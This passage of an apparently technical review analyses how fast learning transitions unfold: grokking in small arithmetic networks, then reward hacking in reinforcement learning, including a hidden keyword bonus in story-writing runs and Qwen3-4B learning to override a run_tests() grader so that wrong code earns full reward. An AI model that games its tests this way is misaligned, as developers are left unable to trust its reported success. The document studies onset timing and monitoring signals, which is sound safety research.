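C measures how steeply the loss curves downward in the direction of that feature at the starting point. If m starts at one millionth, it reaches 1% after 9.2/C units of time and 10% another 2.3/C units later. The amount of data needed before the feature can be learned is also proportional to 1/C, at least when the model is strongly regularised (held back from fitting noise). A feature with a weak signal therefore needs more data, starts to appear later, and takes longer to emerge.

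A model may also learn grammar through many smaller transitions. In Catteau and colleagues' experiments, the four most common grammatical relations needed about the same amount of data. But *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), which studies grammatical abilities that generalise late, found that the accompanying attention changes were concentrated in a few heads, which differed between grammatical phenomena. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) split the loss into parts for different directions of movement in the weights. Some parts changed suddenly for particular constructions, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, while the ordinary loss on the same examples fell smoothly.

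The structure behind an ability can also keep changing after the ability has settled. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced how Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects. The models learned agreement early, at first through a diffuse collection of neurons rather than a few specialised parts. In the 1-billion-parameter model, two attention heads controlled agreement early in training and a third controlled it later, although the behaviour had already stabilised. Someone monitoring only the first two heads could have wrongly concluded that the model was losing the ability.

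## Grokking on arithmetic tasks

Researchers can retrain small networks on arithmetic hundreds of times and write down exactly what the networks have learned, neither of which they can do with a full-sized language model. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that such a network can get all its training problems right, fail on unseen problems for another hundred thousand steps, and then learn to solve those too. Researchers have since measured this delay and can partly predict it, but they have studied the length of the final improvement much less.

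### The task and its two curves

Modular arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96, and 95 + 5 gives 3. The quotient x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 division exercises, because y cannot be 0. Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of them and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the exercises.

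Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on unseen exercises stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

The published graph of this best-known example of grokking has a logarithmic time axis, which Zhao notes is common because the delay can span orders of magnitude. The stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps therefore looks as short as the stretch from 100 to 1,000. This makes the final rise look sudden, although it covers up to 900,000 steps, about nine times the delay before it. These readings are accurate only to the nearest power of ten, and the 10%-to-90% width may be well under 900,000 steps, but the transition is still not narrow.

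Power and colleagues deliberately made that run unusually slow by leaving out weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used strong weight decay to train a one-layer transformer on addition with a modulus of 113. The model trained on all its examples at every step. It had memorised them by about step 1,400, and its loss on unseen examples dropped somewhere between steps 9,400 and 14,000. The drop therefore began about 8,000 steps after memorisation and took at most 4,600 steps.

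Published "grokking delays" usually combine the wait before the final rise in accuracy on unseen examples with the width of that rise. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses a typical definition, the number of steps between 99% accuracy on the training examples and 99% on unseen ones, which is reached at the end of the rise. In the division run, the rise itself made up most of this lag.

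### Why weight decay sets the lag

A network needs large weights to memorise the training examples, while a general method can produce the same answers with smaller ones. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) proposed that this difference explains grokking. Training loss is low for any weights above a certain overall size, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that memorises with large weights therefore generalises only after weight decay has shrunk them into that range.

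The length of the wait follows from a short calculation. Let η be the learning rate, λ the weight-decay setting and V the squared weight norm, which is the sum of the squares of all the weights. Once the network has memorised its examples, the error signal is weak, and each step mostly just multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. V is a sum of squares, so it is multiplied by (1 − ηλ)², or about 1 − 2ηλ. After t steps,

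V = V_mem × e^(−2ηλt)

where V_mem is the value at memorisation. If the network generalises when V reaches some lower value V_post, then

lag ≈ ln(V_mem / V_post) / (2ηλ)

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, tested a version of this law on addition with a modulus of 97. They trained ten networks at each of eight decay settings, all with a learning rate of 0.001. The four settings in which every network grokked are these:

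| Weight decay | Step of 99% test accuracy | Approximate step of memorisation | Measured lag | Lag from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 ± 1,229 | 600 | 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 ± 539 | 700 | 4,200 | 3,900 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 ± 320 | 1,000 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| 1.0 | 2,100 ± 374 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The paper reports the lag only in a rescaled form, which was used to calculate the third and fourth columns. For a decay of 0.1, V fell from 13,419 to 1,942, a ratio of 6.9, so the formula gives 1.93 / 0.0002, or about 9,700 steps. The formula's estimates are within about 20% of the measured lag at all four settings.

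A tenfold increase in weight decay shortened the lag, which excludes memorisation time, twelvefold. It shortened the total time only sixfold, which looks like a poor fit to the law. A simple explanation is that memorisation takes up about half the total at a decay of 1.0. Truong and colleagues instead attribute the shortfall to a smaller gap between the two norms under strong decay, but in their figures the ratio V_mem/V_post rises from 6.9 to 10.

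Their formula has ηλ where the derivation gives 2ηλ. Using ηλ would double every prediction in the table. In runs with a decay of 1.0, they measured V shrinking at about 1.41ηλ per step. A rate somewhat below 2ηλ makes sense if the gradient updates that keep the training answers right partly offset the shrinking.

The law is less reliable when the learning rate changes. It predicts that cutting the learning rate tenfold lengthens the wait about tenfold. When Truong and colleagues cut it from 0.001 to 0.0001, the average grokking time rose from 1,760 steps to 100,350, a factor of 57, and one of the five networks did not grok. Other experiments fit the law better. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, trained 7,560 small networks with different combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Among those that grokked, the step at which test accuracy first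 reached 10% was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, found that the relationship was almost exactly proportional on modular addition, after allowing for momentum.

If ηλ sets the pace of the whole process, smaller values should lengthen both the wait and the final rise. None of these papers reports a duration for the rise that could test this. Pracher and colleagues recorded when one type of network reached 10% and when another reached 80%, but measuring the rise requires both times from the same network. The times Truong and colleagues report for a detailed set of ten runs are all multiples of 200 steps, so those runs could not have measured a rise much shorter than that.

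The formula also needs V_post, which is known only after the network has generalised. To forecast the lag, Truong and colleagues estimate V_post by fitting a curve to V over the first 100 or so steps after memorisation and taking the level it is falling toward. Across 60 networks, the forecast was off by 35% on average, and it was too long in 57 of them. Someone who waited for the predicted step before saving extra checkpoints would therefore usually have missed the transition.

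Weight decay can't be the only cause of grokking, because the division run of Power and colleagues grokked without it. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes another cause. Each batch is a random sample, and the resulting noise in the updates can eventually knock a network out of a poor solution. The expected wait then grows exponentially with batch size divided by learning rate. This could explain the division run, which used small batches, but it can't easily explain the networks of Nanda and colleagues, which used all the training examples at every step and so had no batch noise.

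### Is there a critical weight norm?

If grokking happens when the weights shrink to a certain size, that size could serve as a warning threshold. Truong, Doan and colleagues, from the group behind the delay law, tested this idea in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (June 2026). They recorded the weight norm, the square root of V, when test accuracy first reached 90%. With a modulus of 59, the norm was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether the network trained on 30% or 65% of the exercises. With stronger decay it was about 49, and it barely changed across a tenfold range of learning rates that changed the grokking time sevenfold.

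This looks like a threshold, but an intervention showed that it isn't one. After memorisation, the researchers rescaled the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value at grokking. At a learning rate of 0.001, the networks grokked at every level they tried:

| Norm held at | Median grokking time in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.85 times the usual value | 1,492 |
| 1.00 times | 4,077 |
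| 1.15 times | 13,426 |
| 1.30 times | 27,925 |

Over most of this range, raising the weight norm by a tenth of its usual value roughly doubled the delay before grokking. Networks with the highest norm did grok, but they needed more than 20,000 steps, so an earlier experiment that stopped there had made it seem that this norm prevented grokking. Rescaling the weights once, without holding the norm fixed afterward, had little effect because training soon reversed the change.

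The recorded norms also give a rough idea of how many steps the rise in test accuracy takes. With a modulus of 59, the norm was 55.0 when test accuracy reached 80% and 54.2 when it reached 95%. Weight decay at these settings shrinks the norm by at most 0.1% per step, so weight decay alone would need at least 15 steps to produce that 1.5% fall. For a modulus of 97, the same calculation gives at least 24 steps. The full rise probably takes longer, because the gradient usually counteracts the shrinking and these figures cover only the upper part of the rise. But it could still be very short compared with the thousands of steps before it.

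The weight norm controls the timing only if it affects the size of the network's outputs. Many networks include layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values to a standard size and so cancels much of the effect of weight size. When Truong and colleagues added it to a small transformer, the total norm at grokking varied from one setting to another. Holding the norm of one group of weights high in that transformer made grokking take at most about twice as long.

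### Settings in which grokking never occurs

In the March weight decay experiment, none of the ten networks grokked at settings of 0.001 or 0.01, but these runs lasted only 15,000 steps. If V had to fall by the same factor as it did at 0.1, the formula predicts lags of about 970,000 steps at 0.001 and 97,000 at 0.01. At 0.01, V fell from 14,686 to 11,877 by the end, roughly as expected from the measured rate of shrinking, so those networks may well have been on their way to grokking.

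Too much decay causes a different kind of failure. At a decay of 2.0, three of ten networks grokked, after about 44,000 steps on average, and at 5.0 none did. Decay this strong keeps the weights too small for the network to memorise its exercises in the usual way. The optimiser matters for the same reason. These experiments used AdamW, which adjusts the update size separately for each weight. With plain gradient descent at a decay of 1.0, the weights shrank almost to zero and the networks never learned even the training exercises.

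Pracher and colleagues mapped these boundaries on addition modulo 23. With weak weight decay or low learning rates, networks were still only memorising when training stopped after 24,000 steps. At intermediate settings they grokked, and with very strong decay they could not fit the training examples. Their theory also predicts a limit below that last boundary. Between the two, the network can still memorise, but the general solution can't grow strong enough to take over. Near this limit, grokking takes longer and longer.

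A network can also generalise without a lag. When Nanda and colleagues provided enough training data, the losses on training and unseen examples fell together. On a task called sparse parity, where the answer depends on three bits out of 20 or more, Truong and colleagues found that networks learned to answer training and unseen examples at about the same time. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that the range of network sizes that consistently show a lag narrows as the modulus grows. For moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no size tested showed a lag in all ten runs.

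Chance can determine whether a network groks before training ends. At one setting in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), only one of five networks grokked within 100,000 steps. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reports such failures separately and leaves them out of the average lag, as most studies must, because a run that hasn't grokked has no lag to measure. Average lags are therefore too short at settings where some runs fail to grok.

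### Grokking without learning anything new

The two curves of grokking can appear even in a model that has no hidden solution to learn. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained a linear model, which only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, to match the outputs of another linear model. They counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a small threshold.

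Let r be the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples, with r below 1. Late in training, the losses on training and unseen examples fall exponentially at the same rate, but the loss on unseen examples is larger by a factor of

1 / (1 − √r)²

For r = 0.9, that factor is about 380. The training loss therefore falls below the threshold long before the loss on unseen examples does, so accuracy on those examples jumps late. The model itself doesn't change abruptly at that moment. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump is an artefact of how they defined accuracy.

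Their formula for accuracy implies that it rises from 10% to 90% while the loss falls by a factor of 171. If the loss falls at a constant exponential rate, this rise takes almost 90% as long as the lag, which corresponds to a 380-fold fall. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in several other simple statistical models.

Kim derived the 1/(ηλ) timing law exactly for linear models, and Pracher and colleagues point out that the law by itself can't show whether a network is learning new features. The law also doesn't explain why accuracy rises sharply. Pracher and colleagues suggest a threshold effect, in which the network's answer becomes correct once the correct option scores higher than every wrong one. If this happens for many unseen exercises at about the same time, gradual learning produces a steep rise in accuracy.

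### Watching the general solution form

In modular addition, new structure really does form, and Nanda and colleagues worked out what it is. Their network places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. One circle works as follows for 50 + 80, which equals 17 with a modulus of 113:

1. The network multiplies each number by 14, the "frequency" of this circle, and wraps around at 113. This puts 50 at position 22 and 80 at position 103.
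2. It adds the positions. 22 + 103 = 125, which wraps around to 12.
3. It scores each possible answer by how close its own position is to 12. The number 17 is at position 12, so it gets the highest score.

The network does all this with sines and cosines. On a single circle, several wrong answers score almost as well as the right one, so the trained network adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Only the right answer scores highest on all five. Removing any one of these frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything else made it slightly better.

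Nanda and colleagues then went back to earlier checkpoints and split the output into the part that uses the five key frequencies and the rest. This gave them two progress measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the general solution improves.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed. It rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

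Up to about step 1,400, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was memorising. From step 1,400 to step 9,400, the training and test losses hardly changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was gradually switching to the general solution on problems it already got right. Its answers to unseen problems stayed poor because the memorised part still interfered. After step 9,400, weight decay removed most of that part and the test loss dropped.

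The general solution had therefore been forming for about 8,000 steps before the visible change. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied the same two measures to other mathematical operations, and the restricted loss again began to fall before the network grokked.

These measures are also retrospective, since Nanda and colleagues read the key frequencies off the finished network. To use the measures during training, someone would have to know in advance which algorithm and frequencies the network will end up using. Even with the frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the test loss would drop.

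Measures that need less knowledge were less useful as warnings. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how strongly the weights concentrated on a few frequencies, without specifying which ones. This measure rose sharply only in the last phase, when the test loss was already dropping. The sum of squared weights gave earlier notice, falling smoothly from about step 1,400 onward, but its fall shows only that the network is changing, not what it is about to learn.

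### How far the durations carry over to language models

Grokking experiments repeat a small set of examples many times. In the division run, accuracy on unseen examples began to rise after about 11,000 passes through the training set, and even the networks that grokked at step 2,100 had made about 230 passes. Language-model pretraining uses mostly new text, so a model has less opportunity to memorise its training data before generalising. Fine-tuning on a small, repeated dataset is more like the arithmetic experiments.

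The evidence for grokking in pretraining is still limited. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) asks whether large language models show the same shift from memorisation to generalisation, and how to monitor it without a test set. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* found late generalisation in grammar. It also questions the evidence from large mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Researchers tested those models after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern.

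The delay law doesn't reliably predict the number of steps for language models either. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, which are plausible values for a language model, it would give a lag of about 38,000 steps if V had to fall tenfold. But most language models use some form of normalisation, which weakens the link between the weight norm and the timing of grokking, and their learning rates change during training. Nobody knows in advance how far V would have to fall, or whether a particular ability depends on V at all.

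## A hidden keyword reward in reinforcement learning

Researchers chose the training examples in the experiments so far, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own. A reward can make a habit more common only after the habit has turned up by chance, so the time it takes to spread should depend on how often the model shows it at the start. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment on this with a very simple case of reward hacking, or earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. The flaw was a secret bonus for using one word.

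### Six words in a forest story

Prime Intellect, a company that runs a platform for training models, used Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with about a billion parameters. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 rollouts per step. The prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest, and a story earned the bonus if it contained the chosen word. The prompt never mentioned the word or the bonus. Each run rewarded a different word:

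| Word | Stories with the word before training | Expected number in a batch of 128 | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | More than 100 |

The sixth word, "whisper", was already in 84% of stories. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% at step 100 and was still climbing.

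Another experiment rewarded the word "silver" in short texts that had to follow strict formatting rules. Use of the word stayed near 0% for a while, then climbed to about 50% in roughly 20 training steps.

The step counts are fairly precise. The percentages during training probably come from single batches, since 47.7% matches 61 stories out of 128. In a batch that size, chance shifts the percentage by about four points, which is less than a fast-spreading word gains in one step.

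The starting frequencies are much less certain. All six match multiples of 1/640 after rounding, which suggests that they come from 640 stories, of which one contained "Tuesday", two "copper" and three "ocean". Finding a word in one story out of 640 is compatible with a true frequency from 0.004% to 0.9%, so even the order of the three rarest words is uncertain.

### Why the climb is S-shaped

The odds of a word are the share of stories with it divided by the share without it, p/(1 − p). Suppose that every training step multiplies these odds by the same factor, e^r. The logarithm of the odds then rises in a straight line:

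log-odds after t steps = ln(p/(1 − p)) + rt

where p is the starting frequency. At 50% the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0, so

time to 50% = ln((1 − p)/p) / r

Going from 10% to 90% takes the odds from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, so

width = ln(81) / r = 4.39 / r

The starting frequency appears in the first formula but not in the second.

When the log-odds grow steadily, the word's frequency follows an S-shaped curve. With r = 0.23, the odds grow by 26% a step. While the word is rare, its frequency doubles every three steps, but a rise from 0.5% to 1% of stories is hard to notice. Near 50%, the same growth adds almost six percentage points a step. The curve flattens again near 100% because few stories without the word remain.

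"Midnight" started with odds of about 63 to 1 against. The natural logarithm of 63 is 4.14, and the word took 18 steps to reach 50%, so r = 4.14/18 = 0.23. "Forgotten" started at 11.8 to 1 against and took 11 steps, so r = 2.47/11 = 0.22. The rates are nearly equal, although "forgotten" was about five times as common at the start. They imply widths of 19 steps for "midnight" and 20 for "forgotten". "Forgotten" took about one step to reach 10%, and "midnight" took about eight.

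"Silver" also fits. If "near 0%" means 1%, a climb to 50% in 20 steps again gives r = 0.23. The width is 23 steps if "near 0%" means 2%, and 13 steps if it means 0.1%.

The three rarest words don't fit a constant rate of 0.23. At that rate "ocean" would have reached 50% in 23 steps, "copper" in 25 and "tuesday" in 28. Their actual average rates were 0.12, 0.13 and 0.06. Prime Intellect attributes the extra time to an early "search" phase, and the expected counts in the table support this. A batch of 128 initially contained less than one example of each word on average. About four out of five early batches would have had no story containing "tuesday", and training can't reinforce a word that no story used. The word should still have first appeared within five or six steps on average, so most of its delay came afterwards, while few stories used it.

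Rarity may not be the only reason "Tuesday" spread slowly. Prime Intellect picked words that ranged from natural to unnatural in a forest story, so the rare words were also the awkward ones. As "Tuesday" spread, nine other tracked words changed by more than five percentage points, including "iron" (up 20) and "seven" (up 12), because the model had moved to a different kind of story. "Copper" caused almost no such shift. Perhaps "Tuesday" took longer partly because the model had to change so much else in its stories to use it.

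### Does the rate stay constant?

Whether r stays constant depends on how the training program turns rewards into updates. The model usually writes a group of several answers to the same prompt, and the program gives each answer an advantage, a score for how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group. The updates make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

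*Rate or Fate?* gives the effect of this in the simplest case, where a single number, the log-odds, controls the behaviour. In that analysis by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, an answer with the behaviour moves the log-odds by its advantage times (1 − p), and an answer without it moves them by its advantage times −p. Here p is the current frequency. Averaging over both kinds of answer gives

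change in log-odds ∝ p × (1 − p) × advantage gap

where the gap is the average advantage of answers with the behaviour minus that of answers without it. Three common ways of computing advantages then give different growth:

| Advantage | Growth rate of the log-odds | Rate at 1%, relative to the rate at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group average | ∝ p(1 − p) | 4% |
| The same, divided by the group's standard deviation | ∝ √(p(1 − p)) | 20% |
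| The same, divided by the group's average reward | ∝ 1 − p | 198% |

GRPO, a widely used training method, divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much rewards vary within the group. The last rule, an option called MaxRL in Prime Intellect's documentation, gives rare successes extra weight and comes closest to a constant rate while a behaviour is rare. An exactly constant rate requires a different kind of update, which changes the log-odds by the advantage without first multiplying by the frequency, as in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019). Under ordinary gradient ascent, rare behaviours start more slowly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) also derives this pattern for models that mix several fixed behaviours.

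The first rule in the table is the platform's default, according to Prime Intellect's *Bring Your Own Algorithms*. If the keyword runs used it, the simple theory, with its speed set to match "forgotten", predicts 47 steps for "midnight" and about 420 for "Tuesday", far more than they took. The square-root rule predicts 27 steps for "midnight", 51 for "ocean", 63 for "copper" and 87 for "Tuesday". These predictions are too high for "midnight" and "copper", but much closer for the rare words than those from a constant rate.

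One possible reason is that the program leaves out rollouts with zero advantage, as Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations* explains. If only the bonus makes the stories' rewards differ, every group without the word is left out, and a single story containing it can supply most of the update. Optimisers that rescale each update would have a similar effect. A real network also has many weights that affect whether it writes "midnight", so a theory with one number could only be approximate.

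The choice between the two better-fitting rules matters for the width. These are the widths that each rule implies when its speed is set separately for each word:

| Word | Average r | Width at a constant rate | Width under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 0.22 | 20 steps | 19 steps |
| Midnight | 0.23 | 19 steps | 12 steps |
| Ocean | 0.12 | 36 steps | 16 steps |
| Copper | 0.13 | 34 steps | 13 steps |
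| Tuesday | 0.06 | 69 steps | 21 steps |

These widths are estimates, because the published results give only the time to 50%. But Prime Intellect describes the rare words as following the same takeoff as the common ones, only later, which favours the last column. By that estimate, "Tuesday" took about 90 steps to reach 10% and would then have needed about 21 more to reach 90%, while "forgotten" took about two steps and then 19. Even under the constant-rate assumption, rarity lengthened the delay far more than it lengthened the transition.

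A hack that is rare at the start can therefore spread almost as abruptly as a common one, after a long period in which tests don't detect it. A quick check before training wouldn't help much. For example, the 20-sample baseline in Prime Intellect's *End-to-End Training Run* would miss a habit as common as "midnight" 73% of the time.

Prime Intellect's conclusion that no level of rarity is safe goes beyond its evidence, because the rarest word it tried appeared in roughly one story in 640. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, a behaviour with a frequency of exactly zero stays at zero. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but a run of 100 steps contains only 12,800 rollouts. A habit that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts has a 12% chance of appearing at least once in such a run, unless training on something else makes it more common first.

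### Competition from the intended task

In the forest stories the bonus had little competition. In the "silver" experiments, the model also had to satisfy up to nine visible rules, such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. The training reward was a weighted average:

reward = (1 − h) × visible score + h × hidden bonus

where h is the weight of the bonus. Prime Intellect kept the prompt and the bonus the same and changed only how the visible score was computed:

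| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Steps until "silver" reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All rules must be met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meeting any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the model could not improve its visible score, because the task was too hard or the score was already perfect. Adding a rule against the letter "v" also helped the hack spread, even though "silver" contains a "v". The rule made high visible scores harder to reach, and once those scores stopped rising, the model started earning the bonus.

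Prime Intellect explains this as competition for a limited amount of learning signal. The pattern is plausible, but the explanation is incomplete. When the advantage is just reward minus the group average, the visible score and the bonus add together, so the bonus makes the same expected contribution to the update whatever the visible score does. Competition requires another mechanism, such as an optimiser that rescales the total update or a conflict between using the word and following the rules. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards would also create competition, because variation in the visible score increases the standard deviation and so shrinks the bonus's contribution.

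Whatever the mechanism, competition, unlike rarity, may widen the climb. All five runs started with the same model, prompt and word. If the difference between 38 and 77 steps came entirely from a lower r, the formulas imply the slower climb was also twice as wide. A developer who keeps the intended task learnable might therefore delay the start of a hack and have more time to see it partway through.

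Some of these differences could be due to chance, because Prime Intellect gives only one result for each setting. Each repeat run would have cost under a dollar and taken half an hour. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) ran each of its main coding set-ups ten times and found that the time at which hacking took over varied substantially between repeats. A gap of four steps, like the one between 47 and 51, is therefore weak evidence that the settings differ.

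Evidence on model size is also very limited. With no extra instructions, "silver" took off at step 64 in the 1-billion-parameter model and at step 66 in a 3-billion-parameter version. With an instruction to avoid writing about metals, it took off earlier in both, at step 41 in the smaller model and step 53 in the larger. When told that it could optimise for any scoring pattern, the smaller model took up the word at step 51, but the larger one didn't take it up within 100 steps. Both models belong to the same family and are tiny by current standards.

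This hack is artificial because adding one word earns the full bonus, whereas cheating on a coding test can take several correct actions. The starting frequency predicts the onset of more realistic hacks less reliably. In coding tasks, Deng and colleagues found that a model that cheated more often at the start could take longer to start cheating in most of its rollouts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when a model exploits a flawed judge, the onset also varies with the kind of bias. The log-odds are still a useful scale. Deng and colleagues use them in a simulator of coding runs, but let the growth rate change from step to step with the sampled rollouts.

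### Reward variance as a warning

Prime Intellect also tracked how much the hidden bonus varied within each group of rollouts. This variance was near zero while "silver" was rare, climbed steeply as the word spread, and fell once nearly every rollout contained it. In every run where the hack took hold, the variance peaked within two steps of the word passing 50% of rollouts. At the peak, between 34% and 58% of rollouts contained the word.

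A peak there is almost guaranteed by arithmetic. For a bonus that a rollout either gets or doesn't get, the variance is

p × (1 − p)

which is largest at p = 50%. The peak therefore gives almost no warning. By the time it arrives, about half of the rollouts already contain the hack, and an observer can recognise it as a peak only after the variance has started to fall.

Setting an alarm at a lower variance would help a little. When 10% of rollouts contain the word, the variance is already 36% of its maximum, and with r = 0.23 the word is still about ten steps from reaching 50%. But counting the rollouts that contain the word gives the same warning, and both methods require knowing what the hack is. A developer who doesn't know can measure only the variance of the total reward, where ordinary differences in task performance could easily hide a rare bonus.

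Side effects, such as the sudden increase in "iron" and "seven" in the "Tuesday" stories, may be easier to spot without that knowledge. Prime Intellect suggests monitoring them but doesn't show that they change before the hack does. Questioning the model directly has given earlier warning in at least one case. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) found that, in coding tasks, a score based on the model's answers about flaws in the tests rose about 40 steps before sustained cheating.

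## Overwriting the tests in coding tasks

To cheat on a programming exercise, a model has to write working code that interferes with its own grading, which is more complicated than adding a word to a story. *Steering RL Training* (2025) describes a simple setting in which a small model learns to do this without any hint, and other researchers have since recorded hundreds of runs in it. The cheating starts at very different times, even in runs with identical settings. Judging from several published figures, it then seems to take a few dozen steps to spread, though this is harder to establish.

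### Replacing the grader

The model was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. It practised on medium and hard exercises from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer. Grading then had three steps:

1. The training program defined run_tests(), which contained the checks for that exercise, such as whether the code returns 2 as the median of 1, 2 and 3.
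2. The program ran the model's code.
3. It called run_tests(). If no check failed, the answer earned 3 points, on top of 0.5 for correct formatting.

If the model's code defines its own run_tests() function, that function replaces the real one in step 2. The model can then earn full points for a wrong answer by leaving the function empty or having it print results without checking them. The prompt did not mention this possibility. Developers could easily create the same flaw by accident, since the program only has to load the tests before it runs the model's code.

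The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. They used a separate category for answers that replaced the tests but also solved the exercise.

### From one answer in 1,100 to most of them

Each run lasted 200 steps, with 16 answers to each of 16 exercises per step. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. At that rate, a batch of 256 answers would contain 0.23 such answers on average, or one every four or five steps. "Tuesday" started with almost the same expected number per batch and took more than 100 steps to appear in half of the stories.

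Without any intervention, the model found the loophole in every run after about 80 to 100 steps, where "found" means that hacks outnumbered correct answers in a training step. This threshold depends on how good the model is at the exercises. At the start, about 20% of its answers to the training exercises were correct. If that share stayed about the same, hacks would have crossed the threshold at little more than 20% of answers. This fits a later run in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used the same model and environment. In that run, hacks made up 24.2% of the model's answers at step 80.

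After 200 steps, the model hacked in about 79% of its answers to new exercises. In another 14%, it solved the exercise but replaced the tests, so it interfered with the grading about 93% of the time. These evaluations used other names for the grading function, so the model had not simply memorised the name run_tests(). It probably wasn't confused about the function's purpose either. In a single run where the prompt explained that the function checks the answer and raises an error if a test fails, the model still learned to hack, though only in about 21% of answers.

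The width depends on the choice of measure here too. Late in some runs, correct answers that also replaced the tests became rarer while hacks became more common. The share of answers that replace the tests could therefore level off well before the share of hacks does.

### What brings the onset forward

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs step by step, 305 of them with this loophole. In the other 20, the model could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to examples shown in the prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 0.6-billion-parameter version under 33 combinations of settings. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. They also count an answer as a hack if it solves the exercise but replaces the tests with useless ones, so their onsets are not directly comparable with the 80 to 100 steps above.

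Generating more rollouts per exercise can make the onset earlier, probably because the model comes across the hack sooner. At a starting frequency of 0.09%, raising the number of rollouts per exercise from 16 to 64 would raise the average number of attempts at the hack per batch from 0.23 to 0.92. Each step would also use four times as many rollouts, so the onset could come after fewer steps but more rollouts in total.

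A lower learning rate seems to delay the onset. When Deng and colleagues used a rate of 0.00003 instead of 0.00007, different groups of runs had identical median onsets. This is probably because most of the runs never reached 50%, in which case the researchers record the last training step as the onset.

The order of the exercises also matters. Hacking took over earlier with the easy exercises first than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard exercises late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. A formula from Li and colleagues shows how strong this effect can be. If k of the K answers to an exercise pass, and the rest fail with the same reward, GRPO gives each passing answer an advantage of

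√((K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k))

With 16 answers, a hack gets an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only answer that passes. If eight answers pass, each gets 0.97, and if all 16 pass, each gets zero. Training therefore reinforces a hack almost four times as strongly on an exercise where every honest attempt fails as on one where half of the answers pass.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested the role of honest success more directly, with a similar loophole and two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. From the first step, both models replaced the tests in many answers, but with real checks that their own code failed. Between about steps 10 and 25, they went back to attempting the exercises. From about step 25, they replaced the tests again, this time with versions that only printed results, and successful hacks became dominant. The pattern appeared in all five runs of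 each model. A developer who tested either model at step 20 could have concluded that an early problem had gone away.

The return to hacking depended on how often honest answers earned a reward. When the exercises were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but the weaker Llama model did return to it. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner. These results are consistent with the "silver" experiments, where the intended task competed with the hidden bonus.

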